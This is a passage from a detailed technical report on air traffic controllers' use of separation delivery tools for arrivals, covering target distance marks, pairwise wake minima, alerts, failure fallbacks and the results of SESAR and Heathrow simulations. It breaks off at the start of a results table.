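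The finding concerns what controllers would do in a simulation, so it doesn't establish how often they do it at a working airport. It shows why controllers need to know which limit a mark is based on. Two 3-mile targets may look identical but allow different actions, so the SESAR Joint Undertaking recommends that the display distinguish them.

### Has the controller kept final authority?

A controller can have formal authority without effective authority, or the reverse. Formal authority is the right and duty, under the rules, to make a decision. Effective authority is the ability to judge a target distance and change the plan in the time available.

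There are two main reasons to think that controllers have kept their authority. First, the tool sends nothing to the aircraft. A pilot turns or slows down because a controller says to, and the controller can give an instruction other than the one that would bring the aircraft to the mark. Second, controllers never set the minima. A controller who had memorized the ICAO table could not decide that 4 miles was enough where the table required 5. On this view, the tool has only replaced one official number with another.

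However, controllers used to look up each pair of aircraft in the table themselves and then decide how much distance to add for compression. The tool now does the lookup, and the airport's choice of indicators determines whether it also allows for compression. If the display shows only the final target distance (FTD), the SESAR Joint Undertaking requires the final approach controller to add room for compression. If it shows the initial target distance (ITD), software calculates most of that allowance. The controller has the same formal authority in both cases, but the controller's own reasoning determines less of the final gap when the ITD is shown.

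The strongest reason to doubt that controllers have kept final authority is that they usually cannot tell from memory whether a pairwise target distance is correct. The older tables were coarse partly because people had to learn them. The ICAO table has 7 wake distances and the European six-category table has 18. A 20-category table has up to 400 combinations, and the full pairwise grid has 10,609, which is more than any controller can learn.

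Suppose, for example, that an Airbus A320 follows a Boeing 747-400 into a 30-knot headwind. The correct FTD is 3.4 miles, as in the earlier example. The screen correctly identifies the leader as a 747-400, but the software reads the table entry for a Boeing 767. The wake distance then falls below the 3-mile radar minimum, so the tool shows an FTD of 3 miles.

With the six-category scheme, the controller would know that the minimum for this pair is 4 miles and that this headwind should reduce it by about a sixth, to 3.4. An attentive controller would have some chance of noticing that a target of 3 miles is too short, because it is a quarter below the 4 miles they remember. With pairwise minima, the controller has no such figure to start from, and a target of 3 miles looks normal because it is correct behind a 767.

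The fault could also mislead the tower controller. The radar minimum is now the largest limit, so the display would treat the 3-mile target as a radar limit. A tower controller who saw the A320 and a clear runway might then let it come slightly closer than 3 miles, even though the pair's wake minimum is 3.4 miles.

Supporters of the tool can reply that memory was never a complete check. Controllers could confirm that they had applied the table correctly, but they could not test whether 4 miles was enough behind a particular aircraft. Under the older method, they also had to look up and judge distances under pressure, and some aircraft ended up closer together than the minimum distance.

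Controllers can also compare the aircraft type and landing order with what they know, watch how quickly the gap is closing, and recognise a clearly absurd target. A 3-mile gap for a small aircraft behind an A380 should look wrong to anyone who knows the old tables. If the tool cannot calculate a target, controllers go back to the wake category distances, so they still need to know them.

These checks catch large errors better than small ones. In the invented fault, the landing order is right, the aircraft type on the screen is right and the gap looks steady. The 0.4-mile shortfall comes from a table the controller cannot see. The reply therefore shows that controllers can still supervise the traffic and some of the tool's inputs, but not that they can verify the distance for each pair of aircraft. They depend on the provider's testing and on automatic checks for that.

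The controller's effective authority also depends on how much time is left to act. Suppose the controller in the example has placed the A320 3.7 miles behind the 747-400 when the leader reaches the deceleration fix, allowing 0.7 miles for compression. The A320 is then 7.7 miles from the runway. At 130 knots over the ground, it will reach the 4-mile point in 102 seconds, after which a speed instruction is no longer advisable. If the controller discovers the error at once, slowing the A320 by about 14 knots would recover the missing 0.4 miles. If the controller discovers it a minute later, the A320 would have to slow by about 34 knots, even if the crew responded immediately, so a go-around would be more realistic.

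The controller has the same formal authority throughout those 102 seconds but fewer useful options as they pass, so the authority to intervene is most useful when the controller learns of the error early. A go-around adds work for the crew and for the controllers who must fit the aircraft back into the stream. Closer spacing also puts more aircraft on the approach at once, so one problem can cause several go-arounds.

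Controllers still decide when to turn each aircraft, how closely to approach the target mark and when to abandon the plan. If they doubt a target, they can reject it by leaving more room. But they no longer have an independent way to recognise a small error in the target distance, so they have less authority over it than over the aircraft.

Providers can choose how much of that independent check to give up. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the research behind the pairwise minima could also produce a table of wake categories tailored to one airport's traffic. If the table were simple enough, controllers could apply it without a tool. The table would provide less capacity than pairwise separation, but controllers could again compare the indicator with a distance they knew.

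## How the display lets controllers use, change or ignore a target

A controller who doubts a target distance can leave more room without touching the tool, but has to use the display to correct the landing order, ask for a larger gap or remove a mark. The requirements below come from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's operating description, unless another source is named. Researchers checked most of them in real-time simulations, and each airport can adapt them.

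### One arrival, from the turn to the runway

Under the ICAO wake categories, an Airbus A320 following a Boeing 747-400 into the 30-knot headwind of the earlier example has a final target distance (FTD) of 4.2 miles and an initial target distance (ITD) of 5.2 miles.

When the A320 enters the area where the tool displays marks, the intermediate approach controller finds the aircraft's ITD mark. The aircraft then turns onto base leg, the stretch roughly at right angles to the runway, with 15 to 25 miles still to fly. Controllers need to know the spacing before they decide when the aircraft should make its last turn. An early mark shows them the spacing, but only if the landing order is already reliable. If it isn't, the tool can show the expected distance in a table or in the aircraft's label.

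If the 747 has not joined the final approach either, the tool projects the 747's position sideways onto the approach line and draws the A320's mark behind that point. If the projection puts the 747 ahead of its own mark, and so too close to the aircraft in front, the tool measures from the 747's mark instead. The controller can then aim the A320 at the place it should occupy once the 747 is properly spaced.

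The final approach controller turns the A320 so that it joins on or behind the ITD mark, then adjusts the gap with speed instructions. If the aircraft crosses the mark and there is no time to recover the spacing, the controller orders a go-around.

Once the 747 reaches the deceleration fix and slows, the gap should shrink. The ITD mark therefore slides from 5.2 miles towards 4.2 as the remaining compression falls. If it stayed at 5.2, a well-spaced A320 would look too close.

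The tower runway controller works mainly with the FTD mark, which stays 4.2 miles behind the 747 until the 747 crosses the threshold. If the mark stayed tied to the 747 after that, it would slow down with the 747, and the A320 would fly past the mark and appear to break the minimum. The tool therefore detaches the mark then and moves it toward the threshold at the A320's expected speed, so that it arrives when the A320 should.

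Before the deceleration fix, controllers in the simulations who expected an aircraft to cross the FTD mark could try a speed instruction if they thought it would work. After the fix, they were told to order a go-around. The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants each airport to write similar guidance for each controller position. It also wants training to explain the buffers, because a controller who knows the target contains a margin might let an aircraft continue when it is slightly too close.

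### Where the marks appear and how precise they are

The marks lie on the extended runway centreline, which aircraft follow to land. A controller can therefore compare an aircraft with its mark without measuring a distance against the scale on the radar map.

The tool must show distances in steps of 0.1 mile or smaller, because coarser steps would lose much of the time that time-based separation saves. Rounding the A320's 4.2 miles up to 5 would lose all 22 seconds saved for this pair, and rounding up to 4.5 would lose about 8 seconds.

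The marks must also move at the same rate as the radar picture. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers almost 0.2 miles in five seconds, so a mark that lagged five seconds behind the leader would sit that much too far back, and a correctly spaced follower could appear to have crossed it.

Several marks can share the centreline, so controllers need to see which mark belongs to which aircraft. Otherwise, a controller could turn an aircraft towards a neighbouring aircraft's mark and leave a gap meant for a different pair.

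More marks also clutter the display. Approach controllers in the simulations found the ITD alone as easy to use as both marks together, and generally preferred it. But with the FTD hidden, an aircraft could cross it without the controller noticing. The tool therefore displays the FTD automatically when an aircraft crosses its ITD, which Cappellazzo lists among the safety alerts. Controllers can also call up marks on demand. An airport may hide a mark until its aircraft comes within a set distance, but the rules for automatic display must still ensure that no aircraft crosses a hidden limit.

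### Safety limits and gaps for convenience

The largest limit for a pair of aircraft may be a safety minimum or a gap that keeps runway traffic moving smoothly. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives wake and radar minima a higher priority than runway occupancy spacing and requested gaps. It requires a differently shaped mark for each, so that controllers can see which limit they are working to. In one prototype, the mark's colour also showed which controller position it was for.

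The shape matters most when an aircraft comes too close. Suppose a controller has requested a 6-mile gap behind the 747 so that another aircraft can take off. Compression raises the initial target to about 7 miles. The A320 is 6.2 miles behind when the 747 reaches the deceleration fix, so it is inside that target. It will be about 5.3 miles behind when the 747 crosses the threshold. That may be too close for the departure, but it is about a mile more than the 4.2 miles needed for wake separation.

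If the screen showed only the 6-mile gap requested for a departure, the controller could not tell whether an A320 that cut into it was in danger or merely in the departure's way. After the simulations, researchers recommended showing the wake or radar minimum whenever an aircraft cuts into a requested gap or runway occupancy spacing. If the A320 cannot recover a wake minimum, it has to go around, but if it cannot recover a requested gap, the final approach controller can cancel the gap and let the aircraft land while the departure waits.

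When an aircraft has crossed the ITD for a wake or radar minimum, the tower controller's display shows the aircraft's distance from the FTD mark as a number beside the mark.

### Making room for departures

When arrivals and departures share a runway, the tower controller can request gaps one at a time, or the supervisors can agree on a pattern in advance, such as two arrivals followed by one departure. The pattern applies for a set number of arrivals or minutes.

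The intermediate approach controller enters the request by selecting a flight in the landing list and choosing a gap behind it. The prototype's menu offered 120, 180 and 250 seconds, and controllers could also type another value. At a ground speed of 130 knots, these times equal 4.3, 6.5 and 9 miles.

The extra spacing that a gap requires depends on the pair of aircraft. The A320 already needs 4.2 miles behind the 747, so a 120-second gap adds only 0.1 mile. Between two A320s with a 3-mile radar minimum, the same gap adds 1.3 miles, or 37 seconds. A controller who can choose where to put a departure therefore adds the least spacing by putting it behind a heavy aircraft.

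A request for a larger gap has to arrive while the following aircraft is still on base leg, so the controller can adjust that aircraft's heading and speed to create the gap. The tool must confirm that it has accepted the gap, and should show the reason if it hasn't. Otherwise, a tower controller might plan a take-off in a gap that nobody is creating.

Plans on the ground can change after that. If the second of two departing aircraft is not ready, the tower controller can ask the approach controller to shorten the gap to fit only one departure. Shortening it from 180 seconds to 120, for example, could let the next arrival land a minute earlier. The tower controller makes the last check when the leading aircraft touches down, by looking at how far away the next arrival is. If the gap has become too small, the departure waits for a later one, regardless of the tool's plan.

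### Removing a mark for one pair

Sometimes a target is correct under the general rules but wrong for a particular pair of aircraft. The crew of the following aircraft may have agreed to keep their own distance by eye, which makes the mark unnecessary. A crew may also refuse a separation that the airport has reduced because of the wind, which makes the mark too close.

In the second case, the controller can return to the normal minimum for that pair alone but must record the exception. The SESAR Joint Undertaking suggests a note on the flight strip or a bearing-and-range line, which shows the direction and distance between two points on the radar screen. The record reminds the controller why this pair needs more room while the display still shows reduced distances for the others.

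An airport can also choose to let controllers remove the mark for a single aircraft. If it doesn't, the mark stays on the screen and the controller has to ignore it. A colleague who has not seen the note might then mistake the extra room for wasted space and try to close the gap.

Where controllers or supervisors can switch marks off, the display has to show that someone did so on purpose. Otherwise controllers might not be able to tell whether a colleague switched off a missing mark or a fault removed it.

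### Keeping the landing order up to date

Controllers often have good reason to change the landing order. Suppose a 747, an A320, a Boeing 777 and another A320 are due to land in that order. Under the ICAO minima, with a 3-mile radar minimum, they need gaps of 5, 3 and 5 miles, or 13 in total. If the 777 goes ahead of the first A320, the gaps become 4, 5 and 3 miles, which saves a mile.

That one swap replaces all three pairs, and the tool can't update the targets until the controller enters the new order. At 40 landings an hour, an aircraft lands every 90 seconds, so the controller has little time to enter the change while also giving headings and speeds to the crews involved.

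The amount of extra work depends on where the tool gets the order:

| Source of the order | What the controller does after a change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic flight strips | Moves the strips, as usual | Unavailable at airports with paper strips |
| Arrival manager | Enters the change or has someone else do it | Extra work, and the planned order normally stays the same once aircraft have begun the approach |
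| Automatic detection | Nothing | May recognise the order too late to help with the turn |
| Editable list on the radar screen | Changes the list | Extra work for the approach controller |

Electronic strips best support the controllers' authority, because controllers update the tool when they record their decision. Automatic detection removes that step, but the new target may appear only after the controller has turned the aircraft without one. The editable list can start with the arrival manager's order, so the controller enters only the changes.

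If entering a change takes too long, a controller may decide that a small gain, such as the mile in the example, isn't worth the trouble. The controller would still have the right to change the order but would use it less often.

The list is more complicated when two parallel runways are less than 2,500 feet (760 metres) apart, because arrivals for both share one landing order. In simulations based on Paris Charles de Gaulle, highlighting in the list and on the radar labels showed which aircraft were assigned to the inner runway. If a controller moves an aircraft to the other runway, the tool must be updated too, because different separation minima may apply.

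### Who can switch wind-dependent spacing on and off

An airport can automate the switch to the reduced crosswind minima or leave it to people. Controllers in the first of the SESAR simulations suggested that only supervisors should have the button to activate the reduced minima, to avoid confusion. Several controllers handle the same stream of arrivals, so if one changed the minima, the others might not realise immediately.

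Supervisors are also better placed to choose when to change the mode, because the decision requires the wind forecast, the expected traffic and the full landing list, and approach controllers are usually too busy to study them all. The supervisor announces the change aloud and names the first aircraft it applies to. Approach controllers can propose a different aircraft if that one would be impractical. The display shows the current mode at all times.

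Going back to the normal minima is harder because controllers have to open larger gaps in a stream that is already tightly spaced. The SESAR Joint Undertaking advises making the change between two medium aircraft, because their spacing usually depends on the radar minimum and so hardly changes. Controllers also need advance warning to hold some arrivals farther out. Using the reduced minima only when the wind is expected to last through the whole busy period is better still.

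Supervisors would choose the spacing mode, and controllers would have no button to start reduced spacing. However, controllers could end it without waiting for a supervisor if several crews in a row reported wake turbulence. The tool could also return to the larger gaps automatically if the wind dropped, provided that it showed the new mode and the first aircraft affected.

The tool shows the normal distance until both aircraft have joined the centreline, because wakes are harder to predict away from it. The mark then jumps forward to the reduced target. Under the pairwise minima in the earlier example, the A320's target behind the 747 would jump from 3.4 miles to the 3-mile radar minimum. A controller who wanted to use the extra 0.4 miles could have the A320 fly 20 knots faster than the 747 for 72 seconds. The SESAR Joint Undertaking warns that controllers will not always be able to close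 the whole gap. A controller can safely ignore the new mark in this case and loses only some runway capacity by doing so.

### The American proximity alert

The cone on American controllers' radar screens, a simpler aid, is part of the Automated Terminal Proximity Alert (ATPA). General Aviation News (2011) reported on ATPA's introduction at Minneapolis, where the radar screen showed the distance between two arrivals next to the second one. If the software predicted that the second aircraft would get too close, a cone also appeared, widening from that aircraft towards the one ahead.

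According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2024), a yellow cone appears 45 seconds before a predicted loss of separation and a red one 24 seconds before. The distance readout changes colour to match. Controllers can see the minimum required separation and must complete training before they use the function, according to an FAA course listing, *Automated Terminal Proximity Alert (ATPA)* (2018). The online course takes 90 minutes.

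NASA researchers Prevot and Mercer simulated ATPA together with other new tools for approach controllers. Their version had a third cone, for monitoring, and the length of the cones depended on the wake categories of the two aircraft.

The cones do not include an initial target, so the controller still has to allow for compression when turning the aircraft. The coloured warnings come much later. If the follower is closing at a steady 25 knots, the yellow cone appears when the gap is about 0.3 miles above the minimum, and the red one when it is less than 0.2 miles above. A go-around may be the only remedy by then if the aircraft is close to the runway.

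Controllers may also be able to hide the cones, according to Los Angeles ARTCC's *Automated Terminal Proximity Alert (ATPA)*, a guide for users of a flight-simulation network. The guide is weaker evidence than the FAA's own documents, and it describes the final alert as orange instead of red. According to the guide, controllers can switch off the warnings for their whole display or for one aircraft. An aircraft on a visual approach gets no cone, but the software still measures the next aircraft's distance from it. Even controllers who hide the cones have to keep each arrival's runway up to date, because their colleagues' displays depend on it.

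## How wrong targets are caught, and what happens when the tool fails

A separation delivery tool can show a wrong target distance or stop showing one. Controllers quickly notice when the target distance is missing and can go back to the wake category distances. A wrong target distance that looks normal is more dangerous, because controllers may use it to space several aircraft before anyone suspects a fault.

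EUROCONTROL and NATS quantify this difference in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022), a safety assessment of the tool's design. They define a large under-separation as a gap more than half a mile below the minimum. They allow at most 40 of these per million approaches from an ordinary cause, such as a controller correcting a closing gap too late. For a wrong mark that nobody detects, they divide that limit by 20 because one fault can affect many aircraft. This leaves two per million approaches, or about one every four years at an airport with 135,000 landings a year.

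The limit for lost marks is 100 times looser, at 200 events per million approaches, or roughly one every two weeks at the same airport. It covers events in which controllers restore the gap before it is more than half a mile too small.

These limits are maximums set for the design, and nobody has measured them at an airport. The assessors left industry to work out how reliable each component has to be. They based the limits only on wake accidents because they had no matching figures for collisions.

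### What each alert can detect

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's operating description lists nine monitoring functions and lets each airport choose the ones it needs. The numbers in the table are prototype settings.

| Alert | When it appears | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | The follower is more than 12 knots faster than the ITD mark and would cross it within 60 seconds | A mark in the wrong place |
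| Automatic FTD display | An aircraft crosses its ITD mark | A mark in the wrong place |
| Speed | An aircraft is 20 knots away from the expected 160 in the last 10 miles | Smaller differences |
| Sequence | The order on the approach differs from the list | A wrong aircraft type |
| Wrong mark | An aircraft turns towards another aircraft's mark | A wrong distance on the right mark |
| Wrong runway | An aircraft lines up with a runway other than the one in the system | A wrong distance |
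| Wind | The actual wind differs greatly from the wind in the calculation | Differences below the airport's threshold |
| Time spacing | The time between two aircraft differs from the intended time | An intended time that is itself wrong |
| Tool failure | The tool or a supporting system stops working | A tool that runs but gives wrong results |

The catch-up alert gives little warning when an aircraft closes slowly. A follower flying 13 knots faster than the mark is about 0.2 miles behind it when the alert appears, compared with half a mile for one flying 30 knots faster. An aircraft that closes at 10 knots triggers no catch-up alert, so the controller has to notice that it is closing or wait for the FTD mark to appear.

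The catch-up alert compares an aircraft with its mark, so it depends on the mark being right. An aircraft that stays on a wrong mark triggers neither this alert nor the automatic FTD display.

### A wrong aircraft type

In the earlier example, an Airbus A320 follows a Boeing 747-400 into a 30-knot headwind. The wake minimum is 116 seconds, which gives a final target distance (FTD) of 4.2 miles. Suppose the flight plan lists the 747 as an Airbus A321. ICAO sets no wake minimum between two medium aircraft, so the tool uses the 3-mile radar minimum. At 130 knots over the ground, the A320 flies 3 miles in 83 seconds. The A320 is therefore 33 seconds, or 1.2 miles, too close to the 747, which is a heavy aircraft.

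None of the nine alerts detects a wrong aircraft type in the flight plan. The order and the wind are still correct, and both aircraft may fly at the expected speed. The label on the radar screen shows the same wrong type because it takes the type from the same flight plan.

The crew of the 747 know what they are flying, so the main check is the aircraft type they give on their first call to approach control. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety requirements also allow the crew to send the type by data link, and they require that the controller be able to correct the tool's data. Morris and colleagues describe the same check in the Heathrow design, where the controller compares the type the crew give with the one on the flight strip.

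This check gives the controller the right information before the aircraft turns onto final approach, but it depends on someone noticing one wrong word in a routine radio call. The tool may also give controllers less reason to think about aircraft types afterwards. In the Heathrow simulations, final approach controllers looked more at the marks and less at the flight strips, and so knew less about the aircraft's types and wake categories. Their overall awareness of the traffic fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

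If the aircraft type is right but the tool holds the wrong minimum for it, asking the crew will not reveal the error. Because nobody can memorise the pairwise minima, the assessors assume that controllers will probably miss all but gross errors, and they do not relax any software requirement in the hope that a controller will catch the fault. The provider has to check the stored minima and speed profiles after every change, before the tool returns to service.

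A wrong FTD mark may not appear in the safety records. At a workshop on the tool, participants agreed that an aircraft passing more than half a mile beyond the mark is a significant occurrence that the provider must record and analyse. But an aircraft that follows a wrong mark exactly never passes it, so the provider would learn of the error only from another source, such as a pilot's report of wake turbulence or a later comparison of radar tracks with the correct minima.

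Morris and colleagues used laser measurements at Heathrow to compare time-based separation with the old distances when gaps were half a mile and one mile too small. They judged that, for the same shortfall, time-based separation met the same safety criteria, so by that measure an error of a given size is about as serious under either rule, though not harmless. The 1.2-mile shortfall in the example is larger than any they tested.

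### A wrong landing order

Controllers have a better chance of noticing when the tool has the wrong landing order, because they chose the order themselves. The error usually happens when nobody enters a late change in the tool.

Suppose three A320s are approaching with marks 3 miles apart. A 747 changes to their runway, and the controller fits it in behind the first A320 without updating the list, so the tool still shows the old marks. If each aircraft takes the next mark, the 747 takes the one meant for the second A320, and the second A320 takes the one meant for the third. The second A320 is then 3 miles behind the 747, when it needs to be 4.2 miles behind.

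Two alerts could catch this error. The wrong-mark alert should appear when the 747 turns towards the A320's mark. The sequence alert compares the list with the actual order, which the prototype works out from each aircraft's distance to a point on the approach path. Because this alert depends on aircraft positions, it may come after the controller has committed to the turn. After either alert, the controller has to correct the list so that the tool can recalculate the marks.

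The SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety assessment also covers a fault that is harder to see, in which the sequencing software could show the controller the right order but send a different one to the separation delivery tool. The controller could not find this fault by checking the list and would have to check which aircraft each mark belongs to, which is another reason for the display to make that link clear.

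Two controllers could also change the order at the same time, each unaware of the other's change. The assessors require the software to accept only one change at a time. In 2022, they left open whether the sequencing software could adapt quickly enough if the whole stream had to switch to another runway at short notice.

If the software does not accept an extra aircraft, the controller has to hide the mark of the aircraft whose place it takes and use wake category distances for the affected pairs. This removes the misleading mark but gives the controller more to work out by hand.

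### A change of wind or speed

A wind error can make the screen look slightly better than normal. Suppose the headwind in the example drops from 30 knots to 10 after the tool has fixed its targets. The A320 now flies at 150 knots over the ground and covers 4.2 miles in 101 seconds instead of 116. It would need 4.8 miles to keep the full 116 seconds.

The lighter wind also reduces compression from 0.95 miles to 0.8, because the 747 spends less time on its last 4 miles. If the controller placed the A320 on the 5.2-mile initial target distance (ITD) mark, the gap would be 4.4 miles when the 747 landed. The screen would show 0.2 miles to spare, but the gap would be 0.4 miles too small. According to the Heathrow measurements, strong wakes are also more likely to linger in lighter wind, which makes the shortfall riskier.

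When the tool uses fixed distances, the wind affects only the ITD. If the wind data are wrong, one aircraft after another may cross a correct FTD mark, and the tower controller will start to suspect the tool. With time-based separation, wrong wind data make both marks wrong, and the assessors consider this error hard to notice.

They therefore want the current wind on the controllers' screens. A controller who sees a 10-knot headwind and remembers the 5-mile wake category distance could work out that a 4.2-mile target is too short. With pairwise minima, the controller would still see the wind but would have no remembered distance to check the target against.

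The wind alert is the more dependable check. Each airport sets the alert threshold so that the buffers in the calculation cover wind differences too small to trigger it. The assessors do not consider the buffers enough on their own, because a persistent wind error would reduce the safety margin for one pair of aircraft after another.

When the difference becomes too large under ordinary time-based separation, the tool recalculates the targets and alerts the controller. This is an exception to the rule that targets stay fixed, and the controller may then have to widen a gap. In the example, the FTD jumps from 4.2 to 4.8 miles. Slowing the A320 by 20 knots opens the extra 0.6 miles in 108 seconds, during which the A320 flies almost 4 miles. Speed instructions are inadvisable in the last 4 miles, so the A320 must be about 8 miles or more from the runway when it starts to slow. If it is closer,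 the controller may have to order a go-around.

If the airport is using the reduced crosswind minima, controllers return to the normal minima and may have to break off some approaches during the change.

A fast follower affects the spacing much as a falling headwind does. If the A320 flies at 180 knots instead of 160 into the original headwind, it also covers the 4.2 miles in 101 seconds. Under the old rule, the same aircraft in light wind would have covered 5 miles in 103 seconds, so the tool adds little to this risk. The tool also provides a speed alert, which many controllers working without a tool may not have.

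When the speed alert appears under time-based separation, the controller checks the gap against the wake category distance and acts if the gap is too small. The A320 is 5.2 miles behind the 747, which is enough for now, but the gap will become too small when the 747 slows down. The controller can no longer rely on the ITD to allow for this compression and has to judge it without the tool's help.

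### When one mark is missing

If the tool lacks the data to calculate a target, it must show no mark for that pair of aircraft and display a warning. The controller then uses the wake category distance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety requirements include three aids for this: a table of the category distances, the type and wake category in every aircraft label, and a ruler the controller can drag across the radar screen to measure the gap.

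When a mark is missing, a busy controller may still mistake a neighbouring aircraft's mark for it. If a controller deliberately hides a mark, the assessors suggest that the tool fade it instead of removing it, to remind the controller that the aircraft has no target to follow.

The assessors allow an aircraft already on final approach to continue if it is flying steadily at 160 knots and was behind its ITD mark. Otherwise they expect a go-around.

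### When the wind data stop

The tool can still show marks if it loses the wind data. In Morris and colleagues' Heathrow design, it then places new marks at the old fixed distances. An A320 that has not yet turned onto final approach behind the 747 would have a target of 5 miles instead of 4.2.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety assessment gives airports other options. The tool could show only the FTD at a fixed distance and leave the controller to add room for compression, or it could keep both marks but assume a cautious wind. Alternatively, once the data have been missing for longer than a set time, aircraft already on final approach could keep their last targets if these contain enough buffer, while later arrivals receive targets based on the cautious wind. Each airport sets this time limit by studying how its wind changes.

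No single wind speed is a cautious assumption for both marks. In the example, light wind gives the largest FTD, 5 miles, but a strong headwind gives the most compression. A tool that allowed for both would add 0.95 miles to the 5-mile FTD and set an ITD of about 6 miles. That would protect the pair in either wind but considerably reduce landing capacity.

Some airports measure wind at the runway with a separate sensor. If they lose only that sensor, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's operating description allows them to keep the current mode with a larger margin or return to category distances. Controllers and supervisors must receive an alert in each case, because marks based on old or assumed wind look the same as any other marks.

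### When the landing order or the whole tool is lost

The tool needs a reliable landing order to match each distance to the right pair of aircraft. If the order is unreliable, Morris and colleagues would switch off all the marks at Heathrow and return to fixed distances. Under the SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety requirements, aircraft already on final approach keep their marks, because their order is settled, and all the others lose theirs. The same applies if the tool can no longer calculate new targets but can still display the existing ones.

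The most abrupt failure is the loss of every mark at once. This can happen if the tool itself stops or loses its flight or radar data. Controllers return to wake category distances for aircraft that have not yet joined final approach. For those that have, the published procedures differ:

| Source | Aircraft already on final approach |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Keep their current gaps if controllers consider it safe |
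| SESAR operating description | Keep their current gaps if controllers consider it safe |
| SESAR safety requirement | Return to wake category distances, with some aircraft breaking off if necessary |

The choice matters for the A320 in the example. If it is on its ITD mark when the tool fails, it will be 4.2 miles behind the 747 at the threshold. The category distance is 5 miles, so a strict return to the old rule could force the A320 to go around, even though the wind and the wake have not changed and the gap is as safe as it was a moment earlier.

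That is a good reason to let a well-spaced aircraft land. But the controller has lost the mark that would show whether the gap was still closing as planned, and has to measure it by hand. In their hazard analysis, the assessors let an aircraft continue if it is steady at 160 knots and behind its ITD mark. Their final requirement is stricter. An airport needs to decide before a failure which rule applies, because controllers will have no time to debate it.

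### Why dense traffic makes a sudden loss harder

Returning to category distances is hardest when the tool has been saving the most space. Suppose eight aircraft have yet to join final approach, alternating between 747s and A320s. Without the tool, each of the four A320s needs 5 miles behind its 747 instead of 4.2. The extra distance accumulates, so the last aircraft has to move back 3.2 miles, or 89 seconds at 130 knots. At 40 landings an hour, that is almost exactly one landing slot.

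With pairwise minima, the A320s would have been 3.4 miles behind the 747s. If the airport reverts to the ICAO distances, each pair needs another 1.6 miles, and the last aircraft has to move back 6.4 miles, or about three minutes. If it reverts instead to the European six-category scheme, which requires 4 miles for this pair, the last aircraft has to move back 2.4 miles.

On a day with a 5-knot headwind, an airport using time-based ICAO minima would already have these pairs 5 miles apart, so the failure would require no extra distance. Controllers would still lose the tool's help with compression.

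In dense traffic, controllers must find the extra space while looking up distances, judging compression and giving each crew new headings or speeds. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's operating description therefore calls for the two supervisors to open a holding stack, where arrivals circle until there is room, before the controllers return to category distances. Holding keeps more arrivals from adding to the problem, but it does not help with aircraft that have already left the stack.

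If the marks disappear, the safety assessors expect a sharp rise in workload. As a worst case, they assume that at least one pair of aircraft will come too close before the controllers restore the spacing. They also expect controllers to notice the loss easily but think they may hesitate if they don't know the cause. The tool must therefore send controllers and supervisors a message identifying the source of the failure. Both groups also need regular practice in working without the marks, because the fallback depends on that skill.

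### How far researchers have tested the fallback

After simulations based on Paris Charles de Gaulle, controllers discussed what they would do if several or all of the marks disappeared. They thought they could manage by leaving larger gaps than the six-category scheme requires and accepting more work for a while. They compared this to switching to low-visibility procedures, which they already do in normal operations. If only one mark disappeared, they would measure that gap by hand or order a go-around.

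The controllers' opinion carries some weight, because they know the traffic and had just used the tool. But they were describing what they expected to do, and a debriefing cannot show how many gaps would become too small during a real failure. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety assessment states that the validation exercises had not covered whether controllers could deliver aircraft safely during and after an unplanned return to category distances. The exercises had not covered the return for a single aircraft either. A later exercise, THALIN 3, considered the changes between modes.

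The Heathrow simulations included missing marks and incorrect landing orders. Morris and colleagues report no separate results for those runs, so their favourable overall findings provide little evidence of how controllers coped with the faults.

The assessors also could not rule out that controllers would order significantly more go-arounds with the new minima and tools. They wanted further work on both the tool and the rules for when to order a go-around. This matters because a go-around is the last remedy for most of the errors described here.

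The research behind the minima compared the severity of wake encounters for one pair of aircraft at a time. It did not estimate how often encounters of each severity would occur across a whole airport's traffic. The assessors recommend that each airport make that estimate for its own aircraft and winds, and have its regulator review it. Records of outages and wake encounters from daily operations could then show whether the estimate was right and how well controllers manage when the marks disappear.

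## What trials and daily operation show

Most trials of separation delivery tools have tested whether controllers can space aircraft well when the marks are correct. In simulations they usually can, often better than without a tool. Heathrow's daily figures also suggest shorter delays. Neither source provides much evidence of what controllers do when a mark is wrong.

### The Heathrow simulations

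NATS tested time-based separation in two simulators before introducing it. Morris and colleagues report that ten Heathrow approach controllers and one tower controller completed 51 runs in 13 days in February and March 2012. For the main comparison, the same controllers handled the same wind twice, once with fixed distances and once with time-based separation. The researchers alternated which method came first so that practice would not favour either.

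Landing rates rose in all eleven matched comparisons, by an average of two aircraft an hour and by up to five. The share of gaps below the minimum fell by almost half. Aircraft spent an average of 0.9 minutes less in holding stacks, and controllers' workload did not change. The main drawback was that final approach controllers paid less attention to aircraft types.

At the 4-mile point, spacing became clearly more accurate for pairs with a wake minimum, but not for pairs that needed only the basic 2.5- or 3-mile spacing. This is probably because controllers already know the basic distances, so a mark helps them most when the target varies with the aircraft and the wind.

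The fourteen wind profiles included extremely difficult conditions and did not match Heathrow's usual mix, so the gain on an average day could differ from two landings an hour. The prototype handled arrivals on the departure runway poorly, which reduced the controllers' trust in it.

In July 2012, twelve tower controllers took part in a second exercise of 31 runs over seven days. They handled the higher landing rates easily. Morris and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in workload, awareness or the number of go-arounds compared with the fixed-distance baseline. That baseline had only eight runs, too few to rule out a modest change in go-arounds, which are rare.

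Spacing accuracy at the runway threshold did not differ significantly either, although it had improved at the 4-mile point in the first exercise. Compression may explain this, because the Heathrow prototype marked only the required separation and controllers still had to judge how much the gap would shrink after the leading aircraft slowed down.

### Simulations with the initial target distance

The initial target distance (ITD) is meant to help with that judgement. It is part of what SESAR, the European research programme, calls the Optimised Runway Delivery (ORD) tool. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) reports that EUROCONTROL, the manufacturer Thales and the French provider DSNA tested an early version in 2016, and that NATS ran two exercises based on Heathrow.

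A larger series followed in 2018 and 2019. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's performance assessment, *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V2* (2022), gives the results. It seldom gives the number of controllers, but the Copenhagen results cover three.

| Airport | With the tool | Without the tool | Gaps below the minimum | Traffic per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
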